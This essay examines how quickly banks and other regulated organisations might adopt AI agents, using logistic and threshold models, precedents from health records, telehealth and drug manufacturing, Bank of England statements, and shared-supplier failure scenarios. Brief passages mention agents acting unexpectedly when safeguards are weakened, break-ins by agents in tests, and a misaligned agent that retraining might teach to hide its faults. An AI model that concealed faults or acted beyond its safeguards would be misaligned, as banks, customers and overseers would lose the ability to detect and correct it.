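A bank that repeats its pilot after every model change needs time between changes, and a late rush to adopt AI would leave it very little. Forethought expects a crisis or a shift in political priorities to set off a rush in government. Less dramatic events could start one in any regulated sector by removing some of the frictions that now hold organisations back.

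### Routes to a rush

The quickest way to expand adoption is to widen the permissions of agents that are already installed. The bank dealt with procurement, staff training and the connection to its ledger when it bought the invoice agent, so it can let the agent make payments by changing a setting. It must still validate the new use and remains liable for mistakes. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA sees firms moving from experiments with agents to deployment. The regulator worries most about agents that go from providing information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments at speed and scale. It also warns that a product may need no authorisation at launch but later develop into one that does. A firm that doesn't notice the change won't apply for authorisation.

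Automatic updates can widen an agent's role without any decision by the bank. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor releases a version that also emails suppliers about discrepancies. The agent is now in direct contact with anyone who sends the bank a forged bill. The update bypasses procurement, though the bank's own access controls still apply if the vendor can't change them. Banks normally test updates before installing them, but they may have less time to do so. Hedgeweek reports that the Bank of England expects AI to require more frequent software upgrades across finance, each with more risk of disruption. According to UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, the Bank's July stability report also indicates that frontier AI could shorten the time firms have to deal with vulnerabilities. If a security fix must be installed within a week and comes bundled with new features, the bank can't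 spend six months validating those features.

If three other banks cut their costs by letting agents pay invoices, waiting can look expensive, and a manager who follows them takes less personal risk than one who goes first. That reduces managers' reluctance, but the old software and the shortage of skilled staff remain. The Star reported in December 2025 that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, partly because of the FCA's testing schemes. Cancelled projects at rival firms would give managers a reason to wait, and The Star also reported Gartner's forecast that companies across all industries would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value.

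A government can subsidise adoption, which removes the cost, as the nearly free chatbots did for American agencies. It can also set a deadline, so organisations can't wait. Neither measure gives an organisation better records or more people who can supervise an agent, and a deadline may leave less time for validation.

Rule changes can remove legal obstacles to adoption without making the rules looser. The FCA is working with the Treasury on payments regulation, including whether rules must change to support payments by AI agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. It also plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Business Quarter notes that it is still unresolved who is liable and who pays compensation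 when an automated transaction goes wrong. A bank that knew could estimate what a mistake would cost, so a clear new rule might speed up adoption more than the American agencies did by leaving agents out of their guidance.

A crisis can remove several frictions at once by making caution seem like a mistake. In finance, the crisis might be a wave of AI-assisted attacks that happen too fast for staff to respond. Banks might then let defensive agents freeze accounts and alter software without approval. They would still need to validate those agents, with very little time to do so, and connecting them to a payments ledger from the 1990s would be as hard as before.

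### What a low share can tell

Only about 2% of firms in the British regulators' survey let agents act with little real-time human involvement. A low share is compatible with either slow or fast growth, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

The logistic curve is a simple model of how a technology spreads. If s is the share of firms that have adopted it, s grows at a rate of r × s × (1 − s) per year, where r is a constant. Growth is slow at first because few firms have adopted, fastest at 50%, and slow again when few firms are left to adopt. The odds of adoption, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of e^r each year. They are 1/49 at a share of 2% and 1 at a share of 50%, so growth from 2% to 50% takes ln(49)/r years.

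| Starting share | Years to reach 50% if r = 0.3 | If r = 1 | If r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 13.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

At r = 1, starting from 5% instead of 2% saves about a year. Raising r from 1 to 3, with a 2% start, saves 2.6 years. The growth rate therefore matters more, but a single survey can't measure it.

Even two surveys would give a poor estimate of r this early, because the 2% is only two firms out of 105. If five out of 105 gave the same answer next year, the estimate would be about 0.95, but a difference of three firms could easily be chance. The curve also assumes that r stays constant, and any of the routes to a rush could change it.

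A threshold model, in which each firm adopts once enough others have, fits better when firms mainly watch each other. Bank compliance departments often want to know whether any other bank has done the same thing and how the regulator reacted. Suppose two banks out of 100 let agents pay any invoice. Another eight will do so once two banks have, 40 more once ten have, and the last 50 once half the sector has. Adoption then goes from 2 to 10 to 50 to 100 in three steps. But if the group of eight waits for three banks instead of two, adoption stays at two indefinitely.

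A survey at the start would find 2% adoption in both cases. In the second case, one more bank adopting AI would set off the whole sequence, so a regulator that approved a single application might cause far more adoption than it intended. Asking firms what they are waiting for would be more informative than counting how many have adopted it.

### Electronic health records after 2009

American hospitals adopted electronic records in a rush that the government paid for. In 2008, about 9% of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system, which holds information such as doctors' notes, medication lists and test results. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments that eventually totaled more than $30 billion. To qualify, they had to buy certified software and show they were using it, for instance by entering drug orders electronically. The payments began in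 2011, and hospitals that didn't comply faced cuts to their Medicare income from late 2014.

The share of hospitals with a basic system was about 16% in 2010, 44% in 2012 and 76% in 2014. On a logistic curve, the annual growth rate r was about 0.3 from 2008 to 2010 and 0.7 over the next four years. Projecting the earlier rate forward from 2010 would have given 37% for 2014, about half the actual share.

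The subsidy probably caused much of this growth. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals that weren't. Annual growth in adoption rose from about 3 percentage points to 14 among eligible hospitals, and from almost nothing to about 3 among the others, so the subsidy seems to have added roughly 8 points a year.

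Hospitals discovered some of the safety problems with electronic health records only after installing them. In a study of more than 2,300 hospitals, David Classen and colleagues used simulated patients to check whether the software warned doctors about potentially harmful drug orders. It caught about 54% of them in 2009 and 66% in 2018, when nearly all hospitals had adopted it. This doesn't show that a slower rollout would have been safer for patients, because paper charts give no warnings and the software improved as it spread.

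The certification test was a weak point. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells medical record software mainly to doctors' practices, paid $155 million to settle US government claims that it had cheated on the test. The government alleged that the company had typed in only the drug codes the test required, when the software was supposed to retrieve any code from a standard database. The company denied wrongdoing. The alleged cheating would be human misconduct rather than misalignment, but the software would have behaved like a model that does well only when tested. Thousands of practices were buying certified software to meet the government's deadlines, and few could have checked it themselves.

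### Telehealth in 2020

The move to medical appointments by phone and video took weeks instead of years. In traditional Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, telehealth rose from 0.1% of primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April. A logistic curve through these two points would have a growth rate, r, of about 40 per year.

Covid-19 made patients and doctors want remote visits, but the government also had to change the rules. Medicare had generally paid for telehealth only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to take the call. In March 2020 it began paying for calls to patients' homes anywhere in the country. The health department said it would not penalise doctors who used ordinary video apps in good faith. Many states let doctors licensed elsewhere treat their residents, and the Drug Enforcement Administration allowed doctors to prescribe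 controlled drugs without first examining the patient in person.

Prescribing and privacy turned out to be two of the weak points. Done, an online company, used the looser rules to sell easy access to Adderall and other stimulants. In November 2025, more than five years after the rules changed, a federal jury convicted its founder and its clinical president of conspiring to distribute the drugs illegally. In 2023 the online mental health company Cerebral told more than 3 million people that it had shared their information with technology companies through tracking software on its site.

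Most telehealth had no such problems. In a review of the pandemic's first year, the health department's inspector general flagged 1,714 of roughly 742,000 Medicare providers, or about one in 430, for billing that suggested a high risk of fraud or waste. The share of Medicare patients with a telehealth appointment also fell once clinics reopened, from nearly half in the second quarter of 2020 to about one in eight in the last quarter of 2023. A rush into AI agents might be harder to undo, because clinics that stopped offering video calls still had their doctors, while a bank that wanted to stop using agents might already have dismissed its clerks.

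### A technology that stayed slow

Drug factories usually make medicines in batches, stopping between steps to test and store the material. In continuous manufacturing, ingredients go in at one end of a production line and finished tablets come out at the other, while sensors check the material along the way. The FDA encouraged this kind of monitoring in guidance in 2004. In 2015 it approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug made continuously, and in 2016 it first let a company switch an existing medicine from batch to continuous manufacturing. Most medicines are still made in batches.

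A company that already has an approved batch factory has little reason to replace it. It would have to buy new equipment and ask regulators in many countries to accept the change, and patients would get the same tablet. The FDA's encouragement made a refusal less likely but did not remove those burdens.

How fast AI agents spread may depend on whether the technology needed for the next step is already in place. Millions of people already had phones that could make video calls in 2020, so adoption jumped when the rules changed. A bank with a working invoice agent is in a similar position. A benefits agency that must first replace a 40-year-old computer system is closer to the drug company with its factory, and even a generous subsidy might take several years to get it to adopt agents, as happened with hospitals and their own technology.

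### The Bank of England's warnings and firms' plans

In early 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of British MPs that scrutinises financial policy, criticised the Bank of England for a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the financial system as a whole, but that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to deploy advanced AI.

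The wording matches the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), in which the committee also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The warning is based on what firms intend to do. It is a reason to keep measuring adoption, but it includes no estimate of how fast adoption will grow.

When the committee met on 25 September, it had a different kind of evidence, from that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the committee concluded increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when safeguards were weakened. According to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026), the committee said the incidents had drawn attention to how quickly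 the technology was developing. Because the incidents happened in AI companies' tests, they are evidence of what agents might do in a bank, but not of how soon banks will deploy them.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, published an article on the day the September record came out. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that he called for rigorous testing of models before and after deployment. He thought a more formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but didn't want to start with one. This approach would suit gradual adoption, but if adoption came in a rush, banks could be using a model widely before post-deployment tests had found any problems.

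When the committee next met, on 19 November (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026), it judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. The rapid increase that seemed possible in March had therefore not reached the most important work. But the threat from outside had grown. The Bank's November stability report lists more sophisticated agents and more capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, among the developments making cyber and operational risks more prominent. These risks could cause the sort of crisis that makes banks adopt AI in a hurry, even if they plan to go slowly.

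Their plans are modest. In the regulators' survey, few firms used agents for sensitive activities such as starting payments, or planned to within a year. The share of firms communicating automatically with customers would grow faster, from 16% to 34% in a year if every plan went ahead, which implies an r of almost exactly 1. If agents with broad autonomy spread at the same rate, half of firms would have them in a little under four years. If 40% of the planned projects failed, in line with Gartner's forecast, the share communicating automatically with customers would reach only 27% after a year. Then r would be about 0.65, and broadly autonomous agents would take six years to reach half of firms.

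Both estimates are probably too fast for payments, since a bank can more easily approve an agent that answers customers' questions than one that spends its money. They also assume that nothing forces firms to change their plans. The pandemic forced doctors to change theirs: by April 2020 they were seeing two-fifths of their patients remotely, which very few had planned in January. The survey is a fair guide to a year without a large shock, but firms can't tell a regulator whether next year will bring one.

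### When many banks share a supplier

If adoption comes in a rush, many organisations will probably buy from the same few companies, as financial firms already do. In a gradual rollout, banks would at least tend to run different versions of an agent with different permissions, and early adopters might discover a fault in time to warn the rest. In a rush, more banks would be running the newest version at the same time, with the same faults.

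Faults that people notice and report can do less damage when everyone has the same supplier. Suppose the invoice agent makes two wrong payments a day at each bank, and there is a 1% chance that someone reports each one to the supplier. On average, the supplier learns of the fault after 100 wrong payments, which takes 50 days if one bank uses the agent and one day if 50 banks do. If the supplier then needs three days to fix it, the single bank makes six more wrong payments, for a total of 106. The 50 banks make 300 more, for a total of 400, or eight each. If each of the 50 banks had a different supplier, and each supplier's agent had its own equally bad fault, the banks would make about 5,300 wrong payments in total.

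This advantage disappears if the fault appears everywhere at once. An agent used by many banks might handle invoices correctly all year and then go wrong when the banks close their annual accounts on 31 December. No bank would see the fault early enough to warn another. If the banks used agents from 50 suppliers, some of the agents would probably work normally that night, and the banks using them could keep processing customers' payments.

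Even when a supplier withdraws a faulty update quickly, it may be too late to prevent widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, including some at banks, hospitals and airlines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get 99% back online. The company later began releasing such updates in stages.

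A misaligned agent would be harder to correct. The supplier could quickly restore the previous version, but that works only if the older model doesn't have the same fault, and it might reopen security holes that the update had closed. Retraining takes longer and may teach the agent to hide the behaviour. The supplier could instead tell all fifty banks to switch the agent off, but they would then need clerks on the same morning, and many of the people who used to do the work might have left.

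Some damage also remains after a fault is fixed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Suppose several banks use one supplier's model to assess mortgages, and it underestimates how many borrowers would default in a recession. The supplier could correct the model quickly once somebody found the mistake, but the banks would still hold the loans they had made using the old version.

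Using different suppliers wouldn't prevent every simultaneous failure. Two banks might buy different models that run in the same data centre, or agents trained on similar data might sell the same shares in response to the same news. In her letter, Breeden said the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents behave like a herd. Business Quarter reports that one of these, Project Logos, puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market. Breeden suggested that the work could also explore how to make agents' objectives take account of the public interest. A bank can't change agents' objectives by adjusting their permissions.
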